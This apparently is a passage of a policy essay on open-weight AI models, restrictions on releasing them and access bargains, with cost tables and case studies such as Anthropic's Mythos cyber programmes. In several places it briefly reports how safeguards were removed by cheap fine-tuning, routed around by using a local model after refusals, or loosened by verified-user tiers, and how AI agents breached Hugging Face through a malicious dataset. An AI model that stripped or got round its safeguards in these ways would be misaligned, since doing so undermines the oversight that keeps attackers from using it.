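In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting open models can move risk elsewhere instead of reducing it. If countries lose access to these models and have no supervised alternative, some users will turn to informal channels or to suppliers outside Western rules, and others will depend more on foreign clouds. Gomes regards open weights as one of the main ways for countries that cannot train a large model to build their own AI capacity.

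As evidence, Gomes points to chip smuggling and to a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using banned public AI tools. Both show people evading restrictions, but neither involves a state that has lost access to new open weights. If no developer anywhere publishes a better model, that state may find nothing through informal channels except stolen weights.

Gomes's argument about safeguards is stronger. Researchers weakened the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, by fine-tuning it on ten examples through OpenAI's service for less than $0.20. Keeping weights private therefore does not prevent this kind of misuse if the provider also sells fine-tuning. But the provider can at least monitor its customers and close their accounts.

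Gomes prefers to keep weights open and build controls into the chips that run them, but such controls are still largely proposals. Gomes also expects restriction to work better when countries get subsidised access to monitored clouds. An access bargain could provide that access, so Gomes's argument is strongest against restriction that offers nothing in return.

### A ban, a delay or a test

The choice between these forms of restraint depends on how much misuse they prevent and how much useful access they take away. Take the invented country that gains $1 billion a year from frontier access or $916 million from free models four months behind. A six-month delay would leave the free models ten months behind:

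$1 billion ÷ 1.3^(10/12) = $804 million

The country would lose $112 million a year. The table compares this with the results under the other forms, assuming that all leading open developers comply and the best closed models keep improving.

| Form of restraint | Gap after one year | Main effect on misuse | What the country loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on new weights | 22 points and growing | Attackers get no better free models | $211 million a year and growing |
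| Six-month delay | 15 points, then steady | Defenders have time to prepare | $112 million a year |
| Release after testing | About 8 points for ordinary work | Developers can remove or withhold dangerous skills | Mainly advanced security tools |

Delaying the release of weights could have a large effect on bargaining. In the worked example, the commitments cost 30, so frontier access would have to be worth 30 more than the free model. At 2.5 per index point, that requires a gap of 12 points, which a delay of about three and a half months would produce. If closed models stopped improving, however, open models would still catch up, and a six-month delay would only postpone that from about seven months to about 13.

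A delay helps defenders only if they use the time. With Commey's illustrative rates, selected defenders who got a model four months before publication would have a 50% chance of deploying protection before the model was published and before sophisticated attackers found a substitute. With a year's head start, the chance would be 70%. If attackers took an average of three months to find a substitute and defenders took an average of two years to deploy protection, a year's head start would work 11% of the time.

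Releasing weights after testing interferes least with translation, tutoring and office work. Z.ai did a form of this in August, when it carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing GLM-5.3. Testing also leaves a supplier with something to offer, because guaranteed access to a strong defensive model becomes more valuable if developers publish good general models but remove advanced hacking skills.

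Removing those skills can also hurt defenders. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commercial models refused to process the malicious code, so they used GLM-5.2 on their own machines. A version without those skills might have been useless to them. But Ding and Anderson report that hackers used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. Neither case shows how often open models help each side, or what would have happened without them.

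On this evidence, testing is a better general rule than a ban or a fixed delay, with longer delays for models whose dangerous skills developers cannot remove. Testing would not make a bargain hold if it relied on giving health ministries or schools slightly better models, because they could still download good ones.

### Does restraint create the scarcity that the bargain sells?

Delaying the release of free models can get a country to sign by making it poorer. Without the six-month delay, frontier access was worth $84 million a year more to the invented country than free models. With the delay, it is worth $196 million more, but only because the free models are worth $112 million less. If the commitments cost $100 million a year, the country would refuse without the delay and sign with it. Signing would leave it with $900 million a year, $16 million less than it could have had from free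 models without the delay.

This comes close to what Dennis and colleagues call coercion, since the supplier restricts a technology and then offers to lift the restriction as part of a bargain. The charge is strongest when the withheld model poses no particular danger. It is weaker for a model that can hack power stations, because the countries that lose a free download are also safer from attackers who would have used it. One test is whether a government would restrict the same weights if it had no bargain to offer. The same question applies to China's draft, since it would make some exports easier for WAICO members.

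A supplier could avoid profiting from the restraint by guaranteeing every state hosted access to the withheld models, whether or not it signed an agreement. The country would keep roughly $916 million, and only the remaining $84 million would depend on its signature. The host could also monitor use. But governments that wanted to run the withheld models offline or out of a foreign power's reach still could not. The supplier would also need the developers' consent, and many of the best open models belong to companies in China.

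## What can a benefit guarantee still offer that a download cannot?

A benefit guarantee can still offer the strongest cyber-defence models, a promise of future versions, machines and money, expert help, and a vote on how frontier systems are used. A state cannot get any of these by downloading today's open weights. But a good is useful in a bargain only if the supplier can also withhold it from states that refuse to sign and take it away from a state that cheats.

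| Good | Is it scarce? | Can the supplier exclude non-members? | Can it withdraw the good from a cheat? | Will free models erode it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted capabilities | Yes, for now | From the model, but not from many of the fixes | Future use only | Yes, unless the supplier keeps upgrading |
| New versions | Only if open releases slow or stop | Yes | Yes, if it hosts them | Yes, while open releases continue |
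| Funded running capacity | Yes, where chips are few | Yes | Cloud time, but not delivered chips | No, they raise demand for it |
| Money | Yes | Yes | Future payments only | No |
| Help with testing and incidents | Yes, experts are few | Mostly | Future help only | Partly |
| A say in governance | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the rules allow it | Only if open models reach the frontier |

### Who can use the restricted cyber models

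In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June, in over 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic did not name the countries. IDM's *Anthropic Expands AI Cyber Defence Program to ANZ* repeats a Financial Times list of 14 countries, which includes India but no country in Africa or Latin America. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos*.

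Canada's national cybersecurity agency also joined in June. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* points out that this left the country dependent on an American company's decisions. Washington suspended Mythos 5 that month, which showed that access also depended on the American government.

In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with a second scheme for security professionals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers:

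| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised simulated attacks | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, which the US government helps to review | Up to 25 | None |

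Members may work only on their own systems unless they get separate approval. Most must let Anthropic retain their data to watch for misuse, and Anthropic can withdraw access if it sees a violation. OpenAI's parallel programme, Daybreak, gave vetted professionals a model called GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to The Next Web. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes such programmes as a new centre of power because the companies help decide which defenders get the best tools.

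Anthropic's terms require secure accounts and honest use, but do not require any government to limit AI training. The programme therefore shows that a supplier can ration and withdraw cyber access, but not that a state would accept a limit on training in exchange for it.

### What defenders found

Glasswing's partners reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July. The figure comes from only 33 organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. Anthropic found about 5,500 more by scanning open-source software. More than 33,000 of the combined total were high or critical severity.

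Mozilla's results allow a rough comparison with an older model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. The consulting firm Booz Allen reported that one analyst used Mythos Preview to review eight production systems in twelve days, which it said would otherwise have taken a larger team several months (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). A government with decades of old software might value such help highly. But these reports come from Anthropic and its partners, and none compares Mythos with a current open model on the same code.

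Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 of the open-source findings, all of which Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real flaws and confirmed 62.4% as high or critical.

Finding flaws was easier than fixing them. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws reported to them, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counted 97 fixes for 1,596 reported flaws of all kinds in June. Both counts came early in the usual 90-day repair period. By October, Mythos users and maintainers had released over 9,300 patches, still few compared with the total number of flaws. Engineers who can verify and repair flaws are therefore scarce, and better free models would make them scarcer by finding more flaws.

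### When Hugging Face needed an open model

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset and stole credentials. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable OpenAI model, according to Sherman's *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains why its staff analysed the attack with GLM-5.2 after commercial models refused.

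The logs contained real attack commands, and the commercial models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Those models were Claude Opus and Fable, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The staff ran GLM-5.2 in-house instead and did in hours what would usually take days. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company.

In this case, a weaker model that the defenders could use helped them more than stronger ones that refused their requests. Hugging Face did not report trying Mythos, so the case doesn't show that GLM-5.2 matches it. Reading logs is also easier than finding a new chain of flaws. Many ministries lack the hardware and engineers that let Hugging Face run a large model at short notice. The company advises defenders to have a model vetted and ready before an attack, but says its experience is not an argument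 against safeguards on hosted models.

Anthropic's Defense tier now covers this kind of work. A two-day approval target is too slow for an organisation that applies during an attack, so a useful guarantee would enrol a country's response teams in advance. It would also need to address data retention, since few governments want to send stolen passwords to a foreign company. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

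A guarantee here partly provides permission to use a model in ways its safeguards would otherwise block. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 made 50 attempts at multistage cyber operations. Ordinary safeguards blocked all 50 at the first prompt. The same model succeeded in four attempts under the Defense tier's settings and 34 under the Red Team tier's. People who download open weights need no permission, so a supplier that only relaxes its safeguards is offering them a freedom they already have on a weaker model.

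### How much leverage cyber access gives

Many of the benefits of restricted cyber models also reach states that have not joined an access bargain. For example, anyone who updates Firefox gets Mozilla's 271 fixes. A supplier can more fully exclude non-members from scans of software that only their own governments use, such as a tax office's payment system. If a member cheats, the supplier can stop the scans, but the member's government keeps the repairs it has already made.

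The supplier may also hesitate to carry out a threat to withdraw access. Anthropic estimated that an attack on most of its June partners could affect more than 100 million people. Leaving a bank network or a software vendor undefended because its government broke an agreement could also hurt the states that kept the agreement.

In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, so a guarantee that named one model could lose most of its value in a year. A state should instead ask for the best defensive model available at any given time. That guarantee would still be worth having after open models matched today's Mythos, because attackers would have newer tools as well.

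### A guarantee as insurance

A guarantee of new versions is worth little while developers keep publishing good open models, and much more if they stop. *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a T7 paper by think tanks that advise the G7, calls access to AI "fragile and reversible" and recommends binding access rights and continuity clauses. A state that could lose its supply of new free models has a similar reason to want a guarantee.

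Suppose frontier access is worth 100 a year and the commitments cost 30, as in the worked example. The free model is worth 80 if releases continue. If they stop, it eventually falls behind until it is worth 40. Signing yields 70 either way. If p is the chance that releases stop, the state gains by signing when:

70 > 80 × (1 − p) + 40 × p

This is true when p is above 25%. The result also depends on whether the supplier keeps its promise once the state has no good alternative. The last column of the table assumes a 50% chance that the supplier breaks its promise if releases stop. If it does, the state drops its own commitments and goes back to the old free model.

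| Chance that releases stop | Value of refusing | Value of signing with a reliable supplier | Value of signing with an unreliable one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76 | 70 | 68.5 |
| 25% | 70 | 70 | 66.3 |
| 40% | 64 | 70 | 64 |
| 60% | 56 | 70 | 61 |

A state that doubts the supplier needs a chance of 40%, rather than 25%, to sign. A state that dislikes risk would accept a lower chance. If it minds falling from 80 to 40 as much as falling from 40 to 20, it would sign with a reliable supplier at any chance above about 19%.

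A cheaper version of the guarantee would start only if open-weight releases stopped. The state would use free models until then and frontier access afterwards. The guarantee would add 60 if releases stopped and nothing otherwise, so at a 10% chance of a stop it is worth 6 a year on average. That is too little to justify commitments costing 30, but enough to justify the light ones, costing 5, that a small state with no training plans might face. The supplier would also not have to serve the state in years when releases continued.

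There seems to be no published estimate of the chance that open-weight releases will stop. Chinese developers kept publishing models after Beijing's draft export controls, which suggests that the chance is low for the next year, but an agreement might last five years. The United States can also affect the risk that its guarantee would cover. TechRadar describes an American debate about restricting downloads of open models. A ban could prevent some future releases, which would make an American guarantee more valuable. A careful recipient would ask for the guarantee to cover losses that the supplier's own policies cause.

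Insurance against losing access also conflicts with enforcement, because a clause that made access hard to withdraw would reassure honest states but also protect those that cheat. Under one compromise, the supplier could cut off a member only after an independent body had found a violation.

### Money, machines and expertise

Adan and colleagues' framework for benefit sharing has three pillars: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and building capacity, and stopping dangerous capabilities from spreading. Free models affect each differently.

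Redistribution is the benefit that keeps the most value when states can download models, because a download does not pay for teachers or electricity. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes AI development funds, run through the United Nations, the World Bank and regional development banks, to pay for research, infrastructure and public data in developing countries. Such a fund could help a state run an open model, but its other members might object to cutting off a poor country over a training violation. A supplier that paid the state directly could stop the payments more easily, but it would also be easier to suspect it of coercion.

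A guarantee of technology transfer keeps only part of its value when countries can download open-weight models. A copy of a slightly better model adds little, but computing capacity and training are still valuable. *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, includes a proposal that combines both. India's national supercomputers could host multilingual models and provide compute credits, while staff trained government teams from partner countries. Officials would keep their skills even if the host withdrew the credits. The proposal also asks participating countries to commit to open-weight models, so free models would be part of the plan.

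Efforts to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading cannot contain models whose weights are already public. For stronger models, these efforts conflict with technology transfer, because a state that can use a model to find flaws in its own power grid might also use it to find flaws in a neighbour's. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a way to reduce this conflict. Customers can have Mythos scan code they own and receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but they cannot instruct the model directly. An access bargain could offer governments the same service, along with engineers to check and install the patches.

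A benefit guarantee could also include help with testing AI models for threats. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative, a joint international body that would give experts a head start in studying threats from other AI systems and could use its own models to repair critical infrastructure. Dennis and colleagues list cybersecurity and pandemic-detection tools among the things states could share. A state with enough staff can test published models itself, but it can't examine an unreleased one without the developer's consent. Each early warning about a model's threats would lose value once a similar model became public, so the state would need continuing access.

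### A say in how frontier systems are governed

An access bargain can give a state a vote in how AI is developed, which a download cannot. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for a single international AI developer, argues that membership would give influence to states that a technology race would otherwise sideline. It also argues that states would have strong reasons to join even without access to the consortium's internal research, including economic benefits and greater safety. Membership could appeal to governments that chose open weights to avoid depending on a foreign power.

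Leading states have more reason to limit votes than to limit subsidised access, because every new vote dilutes the existing ones. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues reserves its vetoes for the United States and China. A seat would also lose value if the strongest models came from developers outside the agreement, because the council would not govern those models.

A small state might get more from a vote limited to whether a member has cheated and should lose access. That would make it harder to cut off a member arbitrarily, and it would make the other promises more credible.
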